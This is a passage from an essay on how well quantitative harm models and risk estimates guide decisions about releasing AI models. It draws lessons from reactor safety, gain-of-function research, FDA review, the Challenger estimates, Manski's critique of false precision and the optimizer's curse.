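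Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, complained that he had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, and that nobody could follow the whole analysis in that time. He reviewed only the chapter on accidents, and relied largely on Gryphon's own numbers. Because Gryphon had published those numbers instead of just calling the risk "low", a critic could recalculate it.

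The study's influence on policy is hard to tell. Gryphon presented its results in January 2016 to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which was advising the government on what to do about the research. According to the minutes of that meeting (NSABB, 2016), the board already had a draft report from its working group on how to evaluate proposed experiments. The working group may have seen Gryphon's findings before then, since Klotz had read them in December. But the government had also commissioned an ethical analysis, and the National Academies held a symposium on the draft recommendations in March. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Millett, Husbands and colleagues, 2016) summarises that symposium.

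In May the board recommended extra oversight for a small subset of the experiments. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing the most worrying proposals one by one. The study probably had some effect, because comparing experiments is better suited to that policy than to a single decision to allow or ban them all.

Nobody can say whether quantitative modeling improved the policy. If the new policy cut the yearly chance of a laboratory-caused pandemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, decades would probably pass without one under either policy.

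### Structured judgement about new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much better data than the virus researchers, because companies usually test new drugs on large groups of patients before asking for approval. Even so, it doesn't reduce the decision to one number. Under the framework in the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), reviewers describe the disease, existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each, they record the evidence and its uncertainties separately from their conclusions. RAPS, a professional society for people who work on such approvals, describes the framework as a structured way to capture qualitative information.

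If a hypothetical new drug prevents 200 heart attacks and causes 50 serious bleeds among 10,000 patients in a year, those counts alone don't show whether it does more good than harm. Someone has to decide how many bleeds are as bad as one heart attack, and the answer may differ between a frail patient and a healthy one. The comparison also depends on the alternatives. If an older drug prevents 190 heart attacks and causes 10 bleeds, the new drug prevents only 10 more heart attacks and causes 40 more bleeds. The FDA asks its reviewers about existing treatments, which makes them consider what would happen without the new drug.

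Reviewers can also respond to uncertainty without settling it first, by asking for another trial before approval or requiring the company to study the drug's effects afterwards. A developer does something similar when it gives a small group early access to an AI model.

Most of the evidence that the FDA's benefit-risk framework works concerns how well it explains decisions. The FDA's *Enhancing Benefit-Risk Assessment in Regulatory Decision-Making* gives its aims as greater clarity, transparency and consistency. *US FDA's Benefit/Risk Framework Gets High Marks But Could Be Improved*, from the news service Citeline, reports on a consultant's evaluation, which found that the framework communicated the FDA's reasoning well and helped companies plan drug development, although its summaries were hard to find. These findings don't show that the FDA now approves better drugs.

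AI companies could adopt this format now, and a page like this for each release would be more informative than most of what they publish. They would still need evidence to fill it in, and no AI company has a trial that measures a model's effect on the public before its release.

### When officials ignore the analysis

Governments have used cost-benefit analysis for decades to decide on matters such as pollution limits and car safety. In *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, Hahn and Tetlock (2008) reviewed the evidence on whether it helps. They found that the analyses often fell short of widely accepted guidelines in both the United States and the European Union, and that the relationship between analysis and decisions was "tenuous". They found "no strong support" for believing that such analysis had made much difference overall (quoted in *The Quality and Use of Regulatory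 Analysis in 2008*).

This result is discouraging for anyone who expects that simply having a harm-benefit model will improve decisions. It is weaker evidence about what happens when people do a good analysis and act on it. Suppose that 40% of analyses are sound and that officials change the rule in a quarter of those cases. Only 10% of rules would change. If each change made a rule 20% more valuable, the average rule would improve by 2%, which would be too small for researchers to detect even though the analyses were well worth doing.

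Hahn and Tetlock also describe how rarely anyone goes back to check. In a passage that *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation* quotes, they blame a lack of data, money and interest on the part of government agencies, and warn that academics may pick the regulations most likely to give a publishable result. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, looked for US federal rules whose economic merits someone had assessed afterwards in a way that met his criteria, and found five. All were from the agency responsible for road safety, probably because car crashes are common and the police record them.

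### A billion dollars at Kodak

Companies do the same exercise when they use decision analysis. Analysts list the options, put probabilities on the outcomes and recommend the option with the best expected result. Clemen and Kwit (2001), in *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999*, estimated from Kodak's records that decision analysis had contributed about a billion dollars over the decade. They also credit it with promoting careful thought about alternatives and a better understanding of risk.

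The billion dollars is an estimate, not a gain that Kodak measured in its accounts. If analysts expected a new plan to earn $50 million and the old plan $30 million, the estimated gain from the analysis would be $20 million, whatever the new plan went on to earn.

Estimates like this tend to be too high even when the analysts are honest. Suppose a company compares its existing plan with four new ones. All five are really worth the same, but the estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of $10 million. On average, the plan that looks best will seem $11.6 million better than the existing one, although switching gains nothing, because the highest estimate is usually one with a large positive error. For the same reason, a developer that estimates the net value of five release options and chooses the highest will, on average, get less value than it estimated.

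Clemen and Kwit explain that organisations struggle to document the value of decision analysis because each project usually happens only once. *Analysis Placebo*, an article on the website of Lumivero, which sells decision analysis software, argues that many popular methods make people feel better about their decisions without any evidence that the decisions improve. It adds that organisations hardly ever measure whether they do.

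Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012, which doesn't refute the estimate either. It might have failed sooner without the analysis.

### Formulas against expert judgement

The best evidence for calculation comes from psychology and medicine, where researchers can give a formula and an expert the same question and check both answers against the outcome. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined many such studies of human health and behaviour. It compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the evidence, with mechanical prediction, in which a formula or statistical rule does. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The usual explanation is that people gather information well but combine it inconsistently.

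Researchers fit a statistical formula for predicting which patients will relapse to data on patients who have already relapsed or recovered. With 1,000 past patients, they can see which symptoms matter and how much, and can test the formula on the next 1,000. A model of bioterrorism has no past cases to fit, so its structure and most of its inputs are expert judgements, as a committee's decision is. The results for clinical formulas therefore don't show that a harm model will beat a committee.

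Detecting the difference between the methods also takes many cases. If experts are right 60% of the time and a formula is right 66% of the time, researchers need about 1,000 predictions from each to have a good chance of detecting the gap. A company that released ten AI models a year would take about a century to collect that many, and it would also have to find out after each release whether it had made the right choice.

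A smaller part of the finding probably carries over. A company that has ten estimates from its experts should combine them by a rule it fixed in advance, because a manager who combines them by feel is likely to weight them differently each time.

### What carries over to AI releases

The fields differ in how much they have to learn from and how long the lessons last.

| Decision | Data on outcomes | Chances to learn from repetition | How long the lessons last |
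|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | Plenty on parts, very little on major accidents | Many similar plants | Decades |
| Virus experiments | Very little | Few comparable experiments | Uncertain |
| Drug approval | Trials, then reports from patients | Many drugs a year | As long as the drug is in use |
| Clinical prediction | Known outcomes for many patients | Very many | Usually years |
| AI release, cybercrime | Some on safeguards and losses, little on causes | Several releases a year | Months |
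| AI release, biological attack | Almost none | None for attacks, several a year for safeguards | Months |

AI companies can measure how often individual safeguards fail, much as the nuclear industry can with pumps and valves. They can run thousands of tests to see how often a filter misses a dangerous request or a fake customer passes an identity check. They have no comparable data on how many people want to misuse an AI model. The NRC's 1979 instructions suit this situation well because they allowed staff to use risk estimates to compare designs without treating the estimated total risk as decisive.

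Comparisons are more reliable because errors shared by both sides cancel out. If public and trusted access differ only in their exposure scalars, for example, the ratio of the two harms equals the ratio of the scalars. A developer could be wrong about the number of attackers by a factor of ten and still be right that trusted access removes 95% of the harm. But the ratio has the same limitation as Gryphon's. It shows which option is safer, but not whether the added safety is worth the lost benefit.

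AI companies can't learn from a series of catastrophes, but they can get repeated feedback by predicting something that happens soon after every release, such as the number of accounts they will ban for attempted hacking in the first 90 days. If a team makes 20 such predictions with 90% ranges, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true number. If only ten do, the team is almost certainly overconfident, and the company should widen its other ranges too. Good results would be less informative, since a team that predicts account bans accurately may still know nothing about pandemics.

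A company could also test whether its harm model affects its decisions by having the people who approve releases write down what they would choose and why, both before and after they see the model's results. If the two answers always matched, the company would be paying for analysis that nobody uses, like the regulators Hahn and Tetlock describe. The test would take very little effort, though it wouldn't show whether a changed decision was a better one.

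Independent review is the easiest to copy of the conditions that helped in other fields. The Lewis group had a year, members with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, and the cooperation of the NRC's staff. The NRC accepted its findings within about four months and changed its instructions to staff. METR's review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report similarly found that a rating lacked adequate support, but no regulator backed the review. A reviewer who had a few weeks to read a thousand pages, as Klotz did, would find much less.

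Of these conditions, AI most lacks stability. Rasmussen's team warned readers not to multiply its result by the 1,000 reactors that might be running in 2000, because 25 years of new designs would make the calculation invalid. AI developers replace their models within months. The causes of harm also change, partly in response to safeguards. Criminals who can't get past a filter will look for another way in, whereas strengthening a pump doesn't make the valve next to it more likely to fail. A developer would therefore have to repeat its ranking of weaknesses for every release and whenever attackers changed their methods.

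## When the numbers give false precision

False precision means stating a number more exactly, or trusting it more, than the evidence allows. For example, Rasmussen's team published its estimate of the probability of a core melt with a margin of error that the reviewers found far too small. A harm model can also be falsely precise because its results have too many digits, its structure is wrong, or somebody chose its inputs to suit a conclusion.

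### Digits, ranges and structure

Excess digits are easy to see and do little damage by themselves. Anterola and colleagues put the added cybercrime from public access at $67.9 billion a year, but the low and high ends of their baseline range give $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion. A reader can test for excess digits by changing one input to another defensible value and seeing which digits change. If the first digit changes, the later ones carry no information, and "tens of billions" would be a fairer summary.

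Ranges that are too narrow are harder to spot. The best evidence is a record of past ranges that missed the true value, and the next best is somebody else's estimate of the same quantity. In March 2010 the US Congressional Budget Office predicted that new health care laws would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its former director, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, predicted an increase of $562 billion. Neither gave a range, and one that allowed for both sets of assumptions would have been at least $700 billion wide. The economist Manski (2011) calls such disputes "dueling certitudes" in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*.

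If a model's structure is wrong, even a wide range of estimates can miss the true value. The physicist Richard Feynman found an example while serving on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and on earlier flights hot gas had eroded some of them. NASA had a formula for the depth of the erosion. Feynman explains in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the formula came from fitting a curve to data, and that some of the data points were twice or half as high as the curve.

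NASA officials noted that erosion of the space shuttle's O-rings had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all. Gas had also leaked past rings that were only partly eroded, or not eroded, so a ring could fail in a way that the formula for erosion depth left out, and wider error bars on the depth would not have fixed that.

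An event that the model has no place for is a sign that the model's structure is wrong. If a developer catches criminals using a route that is missing from its attack chain, it should revise the chain before taking credit for catching them.

### The Challenger estimates

Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The estimates for the main engines alone were just as far apart.

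| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, who reported to management | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

These figures could be checked against the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that special care could bring it slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no crew. Because the shuttle did carry one, they wrote, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

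By the end of the shuttle programme in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two was 39%, compared with about one in a million if the risk was 1 in 100,000.

None of this proves that the managers were dishonest. Feynman did not claim to know why they exaggerated, and an outsider rarely can know. But when estimates vary with the estimator's stake in the answer, a reader should ask how someone derived the number.

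The other is a rule that changes when the results come in. NASA originally planned to certify an engine for only half the time that test engines had run without failure. When cracks turned up in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, officials set the limit at 1,375 seconds and counted only a broken blade as a failure. Anthropic changed its novel-weapons threshold two weeks before it released Claude Fable 5. There can be good reasons to change a definition, but in both cases a reader can ask what the old rule would have required.

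### Do the objections to extinction forecasts apply to misuse?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. They say a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as a car insurer does, or with a trusted theory. Astronomers can use both for asteroid impacts, because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics. Forecasters have neither past cases nor a trusted theory for extinction by AI.

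That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median estimate among forecasting specialists was 0.38%.

A forecaster can exaggerate every rare danger and still have an excellent track record, so track records can't settle who is right about those dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, it would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

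Misuse estimates are better grounded than extinction forecasts because they compare the world with and without a particular release. One reader of the essay doubted that extinction forecasts have any clear baseline. Making an AI system do what people want is part of making it sell, so nobody can say what development without safety work would look like. A harm model can also be broken into inputs, some of which people can check.

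| Estimate | Available evidence | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses without AI | Surveys of victims, reports to police | Little, although the range is tenfold |
| Share of fake customers who pass identity checks | The developer can run tests | No |
| Novices' success at laboratory tasks with AI | Controlled trials | No, for the tasks and models tested |
| Extra cyberattacks due to one release | Counts of attacks, but their causes are hard to establish | Partly |
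| Share of capable people who would try a biological attack | Almost no cases | Yes |
| Extinction caused by AI | No cases | Yes |

Lohn (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He thinks cyber intrusions are common enough to study statistically, while our uncertainty about existential risk comes mostly from ignorance.

Making an estimate conditional removes only some of its uncertainty. Righetti asked how likely an epidemic would be if a trial had shown a certain uplift. That removes the uncertainty about the trial's result but not about how many people would attempt an attack, and the total estimate is no more reliable than its least reliable input. If the true yearly chance of an epidemic were 0.1%, it would take about 300 years without one to rule out a yearly chance of 1% with 95% confidence. The objection therefore applies almost as strongly to total estimates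 of bioterrorism risk as to estimates of extinction risk, and much less to estimates of cybercrime.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies. Their main reason is that a government owes an explanation to the people whose freedom it restricts. But a company that publishes a model's weights also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, so it seems to owe them an explanation for a *low* estimate. One reader made the related point that if nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, it is hard to be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

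Lohn proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Whatever is left out of 100% is ignorance. Two experts might both put the probability of disaster at 25%, but one has evidence worth 25% for it and 75% against, while the other has 0.1% for, 0.3% against, and no idea about the rest. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the first expert's expected harm is $2.5 billion, while the second's could be anything from $10 million to almost $10 billion. (Lohn warns that these figures don't always work as limits on a probability, especially after combining experts who disagree.) The extra answers are still guesses, but they show when a probability rests on almost no evidence.

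### Strong assumptions, weak conclusions

Manski's criticism covers ordinary estimates as well as rare disasters. An analyst can get a stronger conclusion from the same data by making stronger assumptions, but there is then less reason to believe the conclusion. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility.

Two studies from the 1990s estimated what it would cost to cut American cocaine use by 1%. RAND put the cost at $783 million if the government tried to control supply in the countries that grow the drug, and at $34 million if it paid for treatment. The Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that disrupting supply at the source would cost only a few tens of millions. Officials quoted whichever study supported their policy. A committee that Manski chaired found that neither study was a sound basis for policy.

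This applies to misuse models. Anterola and colleagues had two success rates for attacks on large firms, 60% and 8.4%. If two teams had each picked one rate and published a single total, they would have had the same kind of dispute.

Analysts often say that decision makers insist on a single figure. Manski recalls a colleague telling him that "the client needs a point". In *The lure of incredible certitude* (2019), he concludes that such excuses are justified only in limited contexts. British officials seem able to work with a range, since the government requires departments to give low, central and high figures for the costs and benefits of new legislation.

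### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Honest estimates with well-judged ranges can still mislead someone choosing between options, because the highest estimate tends to be too high, as happened at Kodak. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that it can be large.

Suppose a developer compares three release options. Each estimate of net value is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of $10 billion. The table shows how the result depends on the true differences in net value between the options.

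| True gap between one option and the next | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best one |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.5 billion | 33% |
| $10 billion | $5.4 billion | 73% |
| $20 billion | $2.1 billion | 92% |
| $30 billion | $0.7 billion | 98% |

The original paper understated the problem. Its second row showed the equivalent of $2.2 billion until a reader noticed an error and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction.

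The curse is worse for options that are hard to estimate. Suppose public access and trusted access are equally valuable, but the estimate's error has a standard deviation of $10 billion for public access and $1 billion for trusted access. Each option looks better half the time. When public access looks better, its estimate is too high by $7.9 billion on average, compared with $0.08 billion for trusted access when that looks better. Similarly, a developer that picks the option with the lowest estimated harm will tend to underestimate that harm.

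Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what such options are usually worth, and to pull the shakier ones further. If m is the usual value, τ the spread of true values around it, and σ the standard deviation of the error, then

adjusted estimate = m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose releases are usually worth $2 billion, with a spread of $5 billion. The developer estimates public access at $20 billion, with an error of $10 billion, and trusted access at $8 billion, with an error of $2 billion. The adjusted estimates are $5.6 billion for public access and $7.2 billion for trusted access, so trusted access now ranks higher.

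But with a spread of $10 billion, the corrected estimates would be $11 billion and $7.8 billion, and public access would again come out ahead. No developer has measured enough releases to know the spread, so the correction depends on another judgement. It still seems worth making, because using the raw estimates amounts to assuming that the spread is unlimited.

### Words and colours have the same faults

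A developer that gives up on numbers still has to describe the risk. One common substitute is a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a rating.

Caputo and colleagues give an example of a risk matrix for AI in which a 95% chance of fairly insignificant harm might be unacceptable, while a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable. If the insignificant harm is $10 million and the serious harm is $10 billion, the matrix ranks the two risks in the wrong order by expected harm, which is $9.5 million for the unacceptable risk and $100 million for the acceptable one.

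Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that this is a general problem. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When the frequent harms are small and the rare ones are large, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. AI misuse fits that pattern, ranging from frequent, small harms such as phishing to rare, large ones such as epidemics. Caputo and colleagues say that each category should correspond to a quantity, which lets a reader catch such an error but doesn't prevent it.

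Verbal descriptions have a different problem, which is that readers may not take them to mean the odds the writer intended. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described an intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they'd had in mind, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports how people in 24 countries understood the phrases that the UN's climate panel uses for probabilities. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and understood them better when a numerical range stood beside the words.

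People can also read the same number differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would set the threshold for optimism about a thousand times lower. Still, because she gave a number, others could see what she believed and argue with it.

### Does precision add anything?

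Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether the detail in numerical forecasts makes them more accurate. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics to coarser scales, including one based on the phrases US intelligence analysts use for probability, and scored them again. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and the most skilled forecasters lost the most accuracy. The result didn't depend on short time horizons or on probabilities near 0% or 100%.

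In a related study, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who read assessments with numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky action, and more interested in gathering information first, than those who read verbal ones. Critics of numbers had worried that they would make people too bold. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, answering in numbers made them more overconfident, particularly the ones who were bad at estimating.

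This may not carry over well to rare events that happen once or never. The tournament could measure accuracy only because its questions had answers, and having many questions gave forecasters practice. Its results support writing "70%" instead of "likely", but they provide almost no evidence about whether an expert can tell 0.1% from 0.3%. The example of the two imaginary forecasters shows that ordinary scoring wouldn't reveal whether they can.

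The finding about caution may carry over better, since it concerns how people react to a number, whether or not it is right. But the researchers didn't test whether people react sensibly to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths. And a more cautious decision isn't always better, since withholding a model can leave defenders worse off.

### How to report an estimate

Giving low, central and high figures, as British departments do, is a good start as long as the developer also says which uncertainties the range covers. It should list a source for every input, and write "our guess" where it has no other source. Anterola and colleagues include such a list, and say their evidence is strongest for the total cost of cybercrime and weakest for how well each form of access limits harm.

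Estimates that disagree should appear side by side, with each estimator's role and reasons, because an average hides the disagreement. An official who saw the four engine estimates together would have asked why NASA's managers put the risk of failure more than 300 times lower than their own engineers did.

Manski also recommends reporting results in layers, starting with assumptions that almost everyone accepts, then adding the contested ones one at a time and showing how each changes the result. He and a colleague did this for young offenders in Utah. With no assumptions about how judges choose sentences, the data showed little about whether confinement led to more crime. Adding one theory of judges' behaviour implied that confinement increased reoffending, while adding another implied that confinement reduced it. The table applies this method to the July cybercrime estimate, leaving aside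 any crime that defenders prevent.

| What the reader accepts | Added harm a year from public access | Is it above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion a year | Unknown | Unknown |
| Also the assumed mix of attacks, success rates and losses, and at least a tenth of the assumed extra attempts | At least $1.4 billion | Yes |
| Also all the assumed extra attempts | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion | Yes |
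| Also that cybercrime costs exactly $500 billion | $67.9 billion | Yes |

The last two rows make the figure more exact but don't change whether public access exceeds $1 billion. A developer that only needs to know that can stop at the second row, which leaves critics fewer assumptions to dispute.

Sometimes it is right to refuse to give a number, as Anterola and colleagues did for biological attacks. A developer should refuse when the plausible range is wide enough to justify any of the options and no test it could run in time would narrow that range. It should also refuse when no observation could show the number to be wrong.

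The developer can still publish the parts it has measured, such as how often its filters fail, along with the break-even probability. Whoever judges whether the true probability is above or below break-even should sign that judgement and give reasons, because once it is entered in a spreadsheet as 0.3%, later readers may mistake it for a measurement.
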